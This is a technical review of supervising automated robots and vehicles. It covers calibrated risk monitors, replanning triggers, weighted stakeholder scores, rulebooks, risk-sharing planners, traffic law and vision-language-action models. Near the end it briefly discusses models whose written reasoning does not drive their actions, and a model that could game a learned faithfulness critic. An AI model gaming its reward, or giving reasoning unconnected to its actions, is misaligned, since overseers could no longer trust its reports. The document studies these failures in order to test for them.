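In a simulated crowd of 30 moving obstacles, CERT-Replan reached the goal in 97 of 100 runs, compared with 96 for the filter alone. Switching plans gained little because nearby alternatives often carried about the same risk. With replanning, however, the filter changed the planned commands by 34% less on average.

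The other main test used a corridor with 12 obstacles, where prediction errors became larger and more erratic as the robot advanced. All the replanning methods in the table were tested with the same filter, candidate plans and obstacle movements.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Replans per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 79% | 12% | 9% | none |
| Replanning when the filter falls short | 83% | 9% | 8% | 14.2 |
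| Replanning at regular intervals | 81% | 9% | 10% | 38.5 |
| CERT-Replan | 86% | 2% | 12% | 39.1 |

Suganda and Hu report an 83.3% reduction in collisions, from 12 to 2. With 100 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. Collisions fell by ten points, but the success rate rose by only seven because more runs timed out.

The comparison with replanning at regular intervals is the best evidence that timing matters. Both methods replanned about 39 times per run, but CERT-Replan had far fewer collisions. At a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a successful run took between 35 seconds and the 60-second limit, so even with event triggers the robot replanned roughly once a second.

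Much of the benefit under changing errors came from calibration. A filter that averaged the worst cases but did not calibrate its margins reached the goal in only 4% of runs, compared with 58% for calibration alone and 79% for the two together. The method also avoided collisions in 96 of 100 runs with a learned predictor that predicts several possible futures for each obstacle.

In a smaller set of runs, Suganda and Hu varied how many steps the robot looks ahead, with ten runs for each setting. At 12 steps, no run ended in a collision, but four ran out of time, which suggests that a monitor that looks further ahead can make the robot too cautious. At six steps, the setting used in the main simulations, only four runs reached the goal and four ended in collisions. That is much worse than the main result, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The smaller runs may have used a harder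 scene, but they don't explain the difference.

On a real robot, CERT-Replan reached the goal in nine of ten runs and collided in one, while the filter alone reached it in six and collided in two. The obstacles existed only in software, so the test gives little evidence of how people would respond.

On a robot's onboard computer, the filter took about 39 ms per update, monitoring took another 39 ms and a triggered replan took 262 ms. No measured cycle missed its deadline. But in the main simulations, the robot's horizon is only 0.6 seconds (six steps of 0.1 seconds), and a replan would take up nearly half of it. During a replan, the robot moves at most 40 cm, whereas a car at 30 km/h moves more than 2 m. The Delft driver's score also requires a much longer horizon, over which predictions of other people's movements would be far less reliable.

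### One plan at a time

Suganda and Hu prove that R is an upper limit on the probability that a given plan leads to a violation of size η or more, with any obstacle at any step. The proof has three parts:

1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a loss reaches η is at most the average loss divided by η. If large losses were more common than that, the average would have to be higher.
2. The average of the worst cases is never smaller than the ordinary average, so replacing one with the other keeps the limit valid.
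3. The probability that at least one of several violations occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

Each part makes the limit looser. In test runs with a 12-step horizon, R averaged between 35 and 39. A probability can't exceed 1, so those values are useless as limits on the probability of a violation. R may still work as an alarm if it rises when a plan gets worse. However, the published list of parameters gives neither the risk budget nor the minimum interval. If the budget was below 1 and R was usually around 35, the trigger would have been on almost constantly, and the minimum interval would have determined how often the system replanned. The clear advantage over regular replanning suggests that this didn't happen in the main runs, but the published figures don't rule it out.

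Even a tight limit would cover only one candidate plan, over one short horizon, given what the robot knew when it evaluated the plan. A drive consists of many such stretches, and if each 0.6-second stretch carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, a 36-second drive would have a 45% chance of at least one. The robot also picks its plan by comparing estimates from only 16 samples each, which favours plans whose risk it happens to underestimate.

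A change of plan can also change the errors. The simulated obstacles avoid one another but ignore the robot. A real pedestrian might step aside for a robot that is also moving out of the way, and the recent errors would not reflect that reaction. Suganda and Hu acknowledge this and state that their certificate does not guarantee the safety of the whole system as it keeps moving and replanning.

### Replanning only when it helps

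A trigger can detect a real problem and still be useless if no better plan exists. In *Should I Replan?*, Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated fleets of 5 to 25 robots that follow jointly planned routes, as in an automated warehouse. An obstacle the planner could not see temporarily blocked one spot and delayed the robots that needed to pass. In each of 12,000 experiments, the researchers computed new optimal routes once, at a random moment.

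On average, replanning saved almost no robot time, even before counting the computing time. Only 7.28% of the experiments benefited, although the largest savings reached 200 seconds of robot time, compared with a total of about 350 seconds for a typical fleet. Some fleets did worse because the new routes could run into the unseen obstacle more often than the old ones, and because robots in the middle of a move had to finish it before starting the new plan.

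The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict how much time a new plan would save, and replanned only when the prediction was at least one second. On 3,600 test cases, this achieved 94.6% of the possible time savings. It triggered 301 replans, of which 71 were false alarms, and the worst of those added two seconds. The most useful inputs were delays that had already happened and the extra waiting they would cause for other robots.

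These figures make the method look a little better than it is. Even perfect selection would have recovered only about 29% of the delay on average in the cases where replanning helped, and each experiment allowed only one replan. False alarms also did little harm in the simulation, which included no people who might be frightened by them. But the approach addresses a weakness of the Delft supervisor, which checks whether a score is low but not whether a new plan could raise it. When the vehicle is behind a cyclist and there is a steady stream of oncoming traffic, the driver's score stays low and each new search is at best wasted.

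False alarms do more harm when a person has to undo them. In Zhang, Han and colleagues' *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), a robot follows its own path until an operator steers it elsewhere with a joystick. Under a simple rule, the robot computed a new path every half second for as long as the operator intervened. A learned trigger instead predicted whether the operator wanted a new route or only a small correction.

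In simulation, on a map with narrow passages, the simple rule replanned 30 times per run and the learned trigger 5.7 times. The operator steered for 29 seconds with the simple rule and 20 with the learned trigger. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the operator had only nudged the robot, the simple rule sometimes replaced a path that was already right, and the operator then had to correct the new path.

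The comparison used three runs per method, and the methods also differed in how they estimated the operator's intended destination, so timing may not explain the whole gap. In a test with ten people and a real robot, the difference was smaller, at 57 seconds of steering versus 52, and participants' workload ratings did not clearly differ between the two methods.

The learned trigger still makes mistakes when an operator abruptly changes direction, backs up or peeks into an opening before committing to it. The researchers suggest making the trigger more conservative by increasing a penalty used in training. In earlier simulations, a larger penalty cut replanning from 29% of decisions to 17% without making the predicted paths less accurate. A supervisor could apply a similar penalty to changing the plan, so that it replans only when the gain is worthwhile.

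Chen and Deng limit both when the system replans and how much the plan changes. Their *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) describes robots that build a timber wall alongside people. After each round of work, a camera system determines which parts are in place. If the robots' actions explain the change, the system keeps its plan. If a part has appeared or disappeared for some other reason, the system assumes that a person intervened, and it replans.

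The new plan should change as few assignments as possible. Chen and Deng measure this by counting the parts that were available for installation both before and after the event but were reassigned to a different robot. In one example, a person installs a short stud ahead of schedule, so the system cancels that task and gives one robot a different part, while the other robot carries on.

In 100 simulated builds with random interventions, this method reassigned none of the parts it could have left alone, as expected, because it keeps every assignment that is still possible. A simple planner that started afresh each time reassigned 0.13 parts per replan with two robots and 0.73 with three. In the three-robot team, however, keeping assignments meant the work was less evenly shared than under a slower planner that optimised each round.

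The simulation also left out camera errors. In separate tests on real images, the best model's accuracy ranged from 83% to 98%, depending on the setting. If the camera system fails to detect a part that a robot has just installed, the planner may register it as removed by a person and replan unnecessarily.

### What calibration cannot correct

Calibration works for predictions of motion because the machine can check them quickly. A tenth of a second after predicting where a cyclist will be, it can compare the prediction with the cyclist's actual position. It can therefore adapt to a cyclist who wobbles in the wind, or to pedestrians who change pace more often in a crowd, as long as the next errors resemble recent ones.

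CERT-Replan measures prediction errors only for obstacles that it can match from one moment to the next, so a child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to R. When the child steps out, R may rise within a single step, but a replan that takes a quarter of a second may still come too late. The machine has to allow for a hidden person before it sees one, for example by slowing down or leaving more room beside the van, as one of the Delft experts recommended.

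People's reasons can change even when the predicted motion is correct. The Delft formula assumes that a cyclist minds a car within 8 m. Calibration can improve the estimate of how far away the car will be, but it cannot reveal that this cyclist is carrying a child and wants 15 m, or that the driver has a train to catch. To recalibrate the scores, the supervisor would have to compare them with how satisfied people were, and no sensor measures that a tenth of a second later. A glance over the shoulder or a foot on the accelerator gives a hint, but such signals are occasional and easy to misread, like the nudges of the joystick.

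A stakeholder the designers left out is even harder to detect. None of the Delft scores depends on the drivers queueing behind the car. If the car stays far enough behind the cyclist, all three scores can stay at 1 while the queue grows to twenty vehicles, even if every prediction is accurate. Raising the thresholds or recalibrating more often would not help.

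## Choosing the new plan when reasons conflict

When the driver's score triggers replanning, the planner may find several ways to deal with the cyclist. Passing with a wide gap suits the cyclist but takes the car further over the line. A narrow gap keeps the car closer to its own lane, while staying behind breaks no rule but leaves the driver stuck. Engineers have proposed choosing between such plans by adding up weighted scores, ranking the rules, setting a minimum for every stakeholder, or sharing out the risk of a crash. These methods can lead to different plans on the same road.

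### The Delft trajectory score

In their companion paper, Suryana and colleagues give each candidate trajectory a single number in four steps:

1. Compute every reason score at each time step of the plan and average it over the plan.
2. For each stakeholder, combine the averages for that stakeholder's reasons, using weights that add up to 1.
3. Combine the results for all stakeholders, using a second set of weights that also add up to 1.
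4. Multiply by a balance factor, B, which shrinks as the stakeholders' weights become more unequal.

For three stakeholders with average scores F₁, F₂ and F₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the result is

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

and the trajectory with the highest S wins. In the demonstration each stakeholder has only one reason, so the weights in step 2 have no effect. The cyclist's safety and comfort could have been two weighted reasons, but the formula multiplies them into one score.

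The trigger depends on the lowest score, while S lets a high score for one stakeholder make up for a low score for another. Suppose one plan scores 0.95 for the road authority, 0.95 for the driver and 0.35 for the cyclist, and another scores 0.72 for all three. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher S, 0.75 against 0.72. But its score for the cyclist is below the supervisor's threshold of 0.7, so carrying it out would trigger replanning again. The second plan would not, provided its scores stay near their averages throughout.

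### The test with four candidates

Suryana and colleagues compared four plans on their 7 m wide road with no oncoming traffic. Three overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or wide gap, and the fourth stays behind. With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The wide gap scored highest when the cyclist's reasons were given enough weight, as did staying behind when the road authority's reasons were. Small changes in the weights were enough to change which plan scored highest.

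This should worry a designer who, like most of the Delft experts, puts the cyclist's safety first. The paper describes the winning plan as showing "limited concern for cyclist and policymaker". Giving the cyclist more weight would help surprisingly little under the formulas.

The table shows why, using invented positions for when the car is alongside the bicycle. The car's distance over the line is measured from its centre. The table includes only the safety part of the cyclist's score and omits the driver's score, which hardly depends on the gap.

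| Gap | Side room | Distance over the line | Road authority | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.5 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 2.5 m | 1 m | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Wide | 3.5 m | 2 m | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Each extra metre of room raises the cyclist's score by 22% and lowers the road authority's by 18%. But the authority's score starts much higher, so moving from the small gap to the wide one lowers it by 0.33 and raises the cyclist's by only 0.13. The wide gap therefore wins only if the cyclist's weight is at least about two and a half times the authority's. A designer who gives the cyclist a weight of 0.5, the authority 0.3 and the driver 0.2 still gets the smallest gap.

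The comfort part makes the problem worse because the gain in score for leaving a wide gap shrinks the longer the car has been close to the cyclist. After 10 seconds within 8 m, the gain falls from 0.13 to 0.05, and the cyclist's weight would then have to be almost seven times the authority's for the wide gap to score higher overall.

The medium gap in the table can't win with any weights, because the curves bend so that its score for each stakeholder is below the midpoint between the scores for the small and wide gaps. As the cyclist's weight increases, the winner jumps straight from the smallest gap to the widest. In their published results, Suryana and colleagues likewise describe ranges of weights that favour the small gap, the wide gap and staying behind, but none that favours the medium gap. Some jumps are unavoidable when a planner chooses from a short list, but a method for settling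 conflicts should at least be able to choose the compromise.

Which plan scores higher can also depend on how long the plans are. Suppose the car is 10 m behind the cyclist when the driver's score reaches 0.7. Overtaking takes four seconds, during which the cyclist's score averages 0.4 and the authority's 0.9. Over a four-second plan with equal weights, staying behind scores 0.83 and overtaking scores 0.59. Over 20 seconds, an overtaking car spends most of the plan already past the cyclist, so overtaking scores 0.92 and staying behind scores 0.72. A planner that looked only a few seconds ahead would therefore keep the car behind the bicycle, even with the same weights and formulas.

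A fifth plan might have scored higher than the four candidates. The car could slow down for two seconds and then follow from more than 12 m away, where all three Delft scores are 1. This plan would score about 0.99 over 20 seconds, although the driver would still be stuck.

Suryana and colleagues use the score to compare plans and expose conflicts, not to present the small gap as the right answer. They say that the framework is not an endorsement of breaking traffic rules. They suggest that an approval authority could check whether a car's choices match stated priorities without seeing its source code. They also propose inferring from a car's choice which weights may have produced it. This inference would be rough, because the small gap ranks first both when the driver's weight is high and when all weights are equal.

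### The balance factor

Suryana and colleagues added the balance factor because they hold that a car is not under meaningful human control if its design ignores a relevant person's reasons altogether. For three stakeholders, with equal weights as the ideal, the factor is

B = (1 − D / 0.577) × M

D is the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and 1/3. The constant 0.577 is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. M is the smallest weight divided by 1/3. B is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any stakeholder has a weight of zero.

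The formula for the balance factor B contains no property of the trajectory, so with fixed weights B is the same for every candidate plan. If B is 0.5, plans that score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 end up with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, in the same order. Multiplying by B therefore can't stop the system from choosing a plan that passes too close to the cyclist.

When one weight is zero, every plan scores zero. Suryana and colleagues report that the scores converge in this case and no clear preference emerges. They also write that a designer who wants strict legal compliance may have to change the balance function as well as the weights. But with fixed weights, the balance function multiplies every plan's score by the same positive factor, so changing it could not make a lawful plan win. The change would matter only if the software chose the weights along with the plan, and the software could then pick whichever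 weights gave its plan the highest score.

The paper's worked example is also wrong. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it reports a B of 0.487. D is 0.189 and M is 0.6, so the printed formula gives

B = (1 − 0.189 / 0.577) × 0.6 = 0.404

Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives 0.487, so the software may have used a different formula from the printed one. Suryana repeats both the formula and the figure in his 2026 dissertation. The error doesn't change which of the four plans is chosen, but it would matter if S were compared with a fixed threshold. With these weights and the printed formula, even a plan that satisfied everyone perfectly would score only 0.404.

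A factor based on the stakeholders' scores instead of their weights could change the choice. The simplest version would select the plan whose lowest stakeholder score is highest. Of the three gaps in the table, this rule selects the wide one, because the cyclist has the lowest score at every gap and that score is highest at the wide one.

### Putting rules in order

A strict ranking prevents enough of a lower-ranked good from outweighing a higher-ranked one, which weights allow. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook arranges the rules by priority. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it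 does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, and the only way around it crosses a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. The lower-ranked rule still affects the choice, because among collision-free plans the car would choose the one that violates that rule least.

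The cyclist case is harder because nobody is about to crash. Suppose the rulebook has three rules: leave at least 2 m of side room, keep the whole car on its own side of the line, and avoid delay. All three overtakes from the table break the line rule, since even a car centred on the line has half its width on the wrong side. Assume they all save the same amount of time.

| Order of rules, highest first | Plan chosen |
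|---|---|
| Side room, line, delay | Stay behind |
| Side room, delay, line | Medium gap |
| Delay, line, side room | Small gap |

The medium gap can now be chosen, because it leaves enough room and crosses the line by less than the wide gap does. Anyone can also see the priorities without calculating exponentials. However, the order in the first row matches the experts' usual ranking of cyclist, road authority and passenger. That order keeps the car behind the bicycle indefinitely, although several of the same experts thought the car should overtake.

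Putting a rule against following the cyclist closely at the top wouldn't get the car past either, because the car could satisfy it by dropping back, which would delay only the passenger. Under a strict ranking, if delay ranks below the rule against crossing the line, no delay is long enough to justify crossing. A designer could soften this by splitting delay into two rules, with waits of more than a minute above the line rule and shorter ones below it, but someone would have to justify the one-minute threshold.

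Strict rankings can also pursue the top rule too far. If the side-room rule had no 2 m limit and simply counted every missing centimetre as a violation, the car would always choose the widest gap available. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* deals with this by giving each rule a threshold:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans whose risk is below a rule's threshold count as equally good under that rule, so lower-ranking rules can decide between them. The designer also chooses how to measure each risk, for instance by the average outcome for comfort and the average of the worst outcomes for collisions. The risk estimate takes into account how people react to the car. A pedestrian is more likely to step out if the car slows near a crossing, so the estimate uses different predictions for slowing down and driving on.

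A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can pass an obstacle closely within its own lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The car stays in its lane if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and crosses if clearance ranks higher. If the rulebook doesn't rank the two, it favors neither plan, and the developer may choose. Censi and colleagues think that, ideally, national regulations would set the priorities after public debate, and developers would resolve only what the regulations leave open.

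Public debate would matter greatly for some of these priorities. Censi and colleagues also show a rulebook that puts avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. Under this rulebook, the car hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. If the object were a cyclist, few people would accept this ranking without asking who was likely to be hurt. Another of their example rules measures the energy a crash transfers to human bodies, and placing it above the fault rule could reverse the decision.

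### Minimum levels

Minimum levels rule out plans that are too bad for any one stakeholder, but another method must choose among the remaining plans. A minimum of 0.7 for every stakeholder, as in the Delft supervisor's original problem statement, would forbid every overtake on a 7 m road.

Different minimums for different stakeholders would work better. With a minimum of 0.3 for the cyclist and 0.7 for the road authority, the small gap in the table falls below the cyclist's minimum and the wide gap falls below the authority's, so only the medium gap remains. These minimums were made up to fit the example, and a slightly higher one for the cyclist would exclude the medium gap too. The calculation would also have to leave out the comfort part, because a long wait behind the bicycle would push every overtake below the minimum.

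A planner must choose a plan even when none meets every minimum requirement. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) sorts plans into four levels of validity. A plan that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level, and the car may use it only if the higher levels are empty. When no fully valid plan exists, the algorithm ignores comfort and travel time and minimises risk alone until a valid plan becomes available.

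Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their maximum risk with cyclists on the road ahead. Overtaking them would exceed the maximum, and staying behind is a valid alternative, so the car stays behind. On the Delft road, with an empty opposite lane, a wide overtake might well fall within the limit. The outcome depends on where the limit is set, which they deliberately leave open because they think society has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. They point out that authorities already make such decisions implicitly when they set speed limits.

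A limit on crash risk protects the cyclist from injury, but the cyclist may still feel unsafe, and the limit does nothing for the driver. A full set of minimum levels would need a separate one for delay, and when the vehicle is behind a cyclist on a winding road, there might be no plan that meets both the crash risk and delay limits.

### Sharing out the risk

Among valid plans, Geisslinger and colleagues choose the one with the lowest combined score for risk, discomfort and travel time. To score risk, they first multiply each road user's probability of a collision by the expected harm to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from US crash records, using the speeds and masses involved, the angle of the collision and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They leave out age and gender.

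In a collision, the cyclist would suffer nearly all the harm. If a 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 km/h, with a combined rider and bicycle mass of 90 kg, their formula gives a speed change of 23.6 km/h for the cyclist and 1.4 km/h for the car. Minimising only the passengers' risk would therefore do little to make a planner leave a wide gap.

Four principles then determine the cost of each plan's risks:

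- Overall risk: the average risk across all road users, which should be low.
- Equality: the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which should also be low.
- The worst-off: the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- Responsibility: a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

In an invented case, the cyclist's risk is 0.004 with a small gap and 0.001 with a wide one, while the passenger's is 0.0001 in both. The average risk is 0.00205 for the small gap and 0.00055 for the wide one, and the difference between the two people's risks is 0.0039 for the small gap and 0.0009 for the wide one. The wide gap is better on both measures, which is the reverse of the Delft result with equal weights. The cost function has no term for crossing the line itself, so it treats an empty opposite lane as free space.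 Whether the car overtakes at all depends on how the travel time saved is weighted against the added risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded from real traffic and some built to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the algorithm with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk. With the algorithm, the 100 highest risks to pedestrians and to cyclists were clearly lower, and the 100 highest risks to the car were about the same. But in the crashes that occurred, the two planners caused similar total harm to other road users. The researchers attribute the discrepancy partly to the small number of crashes. The test also left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated people followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

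The equality principle has a side effect that philosophers know as levelling down. With one cyclist, one passenger and equal weights for the principles, the first two costs add up to

1.5 × cyclist's risk − 0.5 × passenger's risk

as long as the cyclist's risk is higher. Raising the passenger's risk from 0.0001 to 0.001 would lower the cost by 0.00045 without making the cyclist any safer. Comfort and travel time would often prevent such a choice, but the formula rewards it. A lower weight for equality would remove the reward.

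The published formula for the responsibility discount also has an error: it divides the overall risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the discount. In a scene with ten road users and equal weights, the combined cost can fall as the risk to the person in most danger rises, if that person's responsibility is above 0.3. Geisslinger and colleagues don't intend this, since they state that the algorithm never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. Dividing both terms by the number of road users would fix the error.

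The planner must also use someone's view of the risk. The cyclist has to guess whether the car is about to pull out, even though the move is already in the car's plan. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that minimising risk from the car's perspective can raise it from other people's. The paper's planner can calculate risk from any road user's perspective, and it drives conservatively when others would find the car's planned actions hard to predict. Behind the cyclist, that would favour pulling out early and visibly over swerving late.

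*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticises Geisslinger and colleagues' approach. As Suryana and colleagues summarise the criticism, it is unclear why the algorithm uses these principles, how it resolves conflicts between them, or how its decisions fit the law and society's expectations. The point about conflicts is persuasive, because even equal weights determine how much extra total risk is acceptable for a fairer distribution, and no argument supports that particular trade-off.

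Geisslinger and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights an example, want a social consensus to set the real ones, and plan user studies. The criticism also applies to the Delft score, since weighting the driver and the cyclist equally is a moral choice too. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on how to regulate such dilemmas. According to Hölzer's review of the book, *Enter Technico* (2025), they argue that the public has to make these decisions, whether it likes it or not.

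### Who may authorise a broken rule

All of these methods can select a plan in which a car crosses a double solid line, but using them doesn't give the car permission to cross. If the developer gives the road authority a third of the weight in the Delft score, they have decided that the other two stakeholders can outweigh the law. A road authority might reasonably object that it painted the line to take this decision away from drivers.

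International rules for automated driving were still pending in early December 2026. In June, UN News (2026) reported on a new regulation that requires automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their systems comply with traffic rules, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. The regulation therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of those countries object.

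The two requirements can conflict when the car is behind the cyclist. Many competent drivers would pass when the opposite lane is clearly empty, but a car that did the same would break a traffic rule. A manufacturer that has to demonstrate compliance therefore has a reason to keep the car in its lane.

Germany already has a law for driverless vehicles. The federal government's bill for the 2021 law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move such vehicles from trials into regular operation. The law firm Rödl & Partner describes a "technical supervisor", a person who takes the place of a driver and may work from a control centre. This person can approve or specify a manoeuvre, or deactivate the vehicle, but doesn't steer. The vehicle plans and carries out every movement itself, and the supervisor only authorises its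 plan.

This arrangement resembles the Delft design with a person added. Software could detect that the car is stuck and propose an overtake, which a human could approve or reject. The decision would then be easy to trace to someone, as meaningful human control requires. However, permission to carry out a manoeuvre isn't necessarily an exemption from the traffic rules, so the law would have to specify whether the supervisor's approval covers crossing a solid line. The supervisor would also need to see the road well enough to judge the overtake, and would have to answer before the gap in traffic closed.

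German law provides for a "minimal-risk state" when a vehicle can't continue. In the wording a Bundestag committee recommended, the vehicle stops at the safest possible place, either automatically or when the technical supervisor initiates it. Stopping makes sense if the road is blocked or a sensor has failed. But a car behind a slow cyclist can still legally drive on, and stopping would only make the delay worse.

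The main argument for strict compliance is that other people expect it. Geisslinger and colleagues write that people who follow the rules can rely on others to do the same. A driver coming over a hill may rely on other cars not to cross the solid line, and an automated car's sensors can't see over the hill any better than a person can. Suryana and colleagues also cite research on regulating robots for the view that the public expects automated vehicles to obey the law strictly. A badly chosen weight also has wider effects than one driver's bad habit, because it affects every car that runs the same software version.

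Manufacturers have copied human rule-breaking before. Drivers often roll past a stop sign when a junction is empty, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta once had a "rolling stop" function that did the same. A software update disabled the function, according to a notice cited by Suryana and colleagues. It saved a little time at junctions that looked empty, but stop signs are there partly because drivers are sometimes wrong about whether a junction is empty.

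The argument for letting automated vehicles break rules starts from situations where obeying a rule defeats its purpose or conflicts with another duty. Suryana and colleagues give the example of a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80 mph, so both obeying the limit and matching the traffic may increase the risk of a crash. A car that can never break a rule will sometimes be an obstacle or a hazard, and human drivers may take risks to get around it.

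Lawmakers can allow for some of these situations in advance. Under a proposal in the Bundestag papers on the German bill, the road traffic act would explicitly require driverless vehicles to clear the road at once for emergency vehicles using blue lights and sirens, and to follow police officers' signals. The car would then follow a higher-ranking rule approved by the legislature, so people would not have to trust the manufacturer's weights in these situations.

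The same approach would suit the case of the cyclist. British law lets drivers cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so the car need not weigh the driver's impatience against the law. A rulebook could include this exception and still require strict compliance at all other solid lines.

Even with such an exception, the car must judge whether the road is clear. A car that spends five seconds in the opposite lane at 30 km/h covers about 42 m, and so does an oncoming vehicle at the same speed. The car therefore needs to see at least 84 m of empty road before it pulls out, or 125 m if the oncoming vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h. A regulator could write that distance into the conditions for approval and test it on a track. It would be much harder to do the same with a weight of one third for the road authority.

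## Supervising robots and vehicles run by vision-language models

The Delft supervisor gets a different route by having the planner lower its penalty for crossing the line. Many newer robots, and some automated vehicles, have no such penalty. They run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns observations into actions and is usually trained on recordings of people performing the task. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy built on a model that already relates images to text. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements.

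*Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of producing those movements. Some models output them as a series of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Others start from random noise and refine it into a smooth motion, so the same images and instruction can lead to different motions. Both kinds still fail often on hard tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, the widely used robot policy π0.5 succeeded 6.91% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model not trained specifically for the tasks, succeeded 22.48% of the time.

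A policy's priorities are spread over billions of learned parameters, so an engineer can't look up how it weighs a cyclist's comfort against a passenger's time. A robot arm's plan may also be very short. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 to predict five seconds of movement and carry out one second before predicting again. Driving models often output a trajectory, which a monitor can check like any other. But if the monitor rejects the trajectory, it has no cost function to adjust before requesting another.

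### Whether the stated reasoning drives the action

Some of these models write out their reasoning before they act. A supervisor could use this text in place of a cost function, but only if the text influences what the vehicle does. For example, the output "waiting for the oncoming lorry" seems to show that a car is responding to a good reason, but the car might have waited whatever the text said.

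*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether reasoning text affects the trajectories of two driving models by replacing their reasoning for the same scene with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had a view of the road or a record of its own recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on one of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, under any condition.

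Another benchmark, VLADriveBench, reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. According to *Drive the Thoughts*, the benchmark found that the model's reasoning did shape its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, did not. VLADriveBench ran the models in the CARLA simulator and checked whether the car sped up, slowed down or held its speed as described in the model's reasoning. The benchmarks' different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Until it is resolved, a developer would have to test whether reasoning shapes actions for each model and each kind of scene.

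*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains how a model's text can fail to match its action. The model may compute both from the same visual features, without using the text to compute the trajectory. Developers have a practical reason to build models this way, because writing out long reasoning takes too long while driving. The text can still match the action in ordinary scenes because both depend on the same image.

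Agreement between the reasoning and the trajectory is therefore weak evidence of a link between them, so researchers test the link by intervention. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) measures how changes in the reasoning affect the trajectory. It also removes an object that the reasoning singled out, such as a pedestrian, and checks whether the reasoning and the trajectory both change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries to strengthen the link by training on about 100,000 driving scenes. Its reward gives equal weight to an accurate trajectory, a correct format and a faithfulness score from a separate learned critic. A model trained this way could also learn to raise the critic's score without reasoning more faithfully, so it would still need tests by intervention.

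### Checking actions against the robot's own plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the robot's text as its plan and makes the actions fit it. The robot might write "pick up the soup" but then grasp the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct after training on the smallest set of demonstrations, and most failures came from the movements.

The method works as follows:

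1. The policy writes down the next subtask.
2. It samples up to ten action sequences for that subtask. Each one ends when the policy is ready to write again.
3. A separate copy of the simulator plays out each sequence to show how it would end.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compares the resulting images with the subtask and answers whether the robot has achieved it.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

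Wu and colleagues tested this with 50 trials per task on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a pot on a stove or groceries in a basket. The table compares the same policy with and without the check, after training on the largest set of demonstrations.

| Test | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Same tasks, reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
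| Same tasks, objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Same tasks, other objects added or swapped | 91% | 98% |
| Same tasks, new camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| Thirteen new combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

The check can raise success rates substantially, but the gain depends on the sequences the policy samples. On the new task of putting the cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, success rose from 30% to 82%. For the milk and tomato sauce, it rose only from 2% to 4%, presumably because hardly any of the sampled sequences worked. A policy trained on only the ten familiar tasks gained nothing on new combinations (18% without the check and 16% with it).

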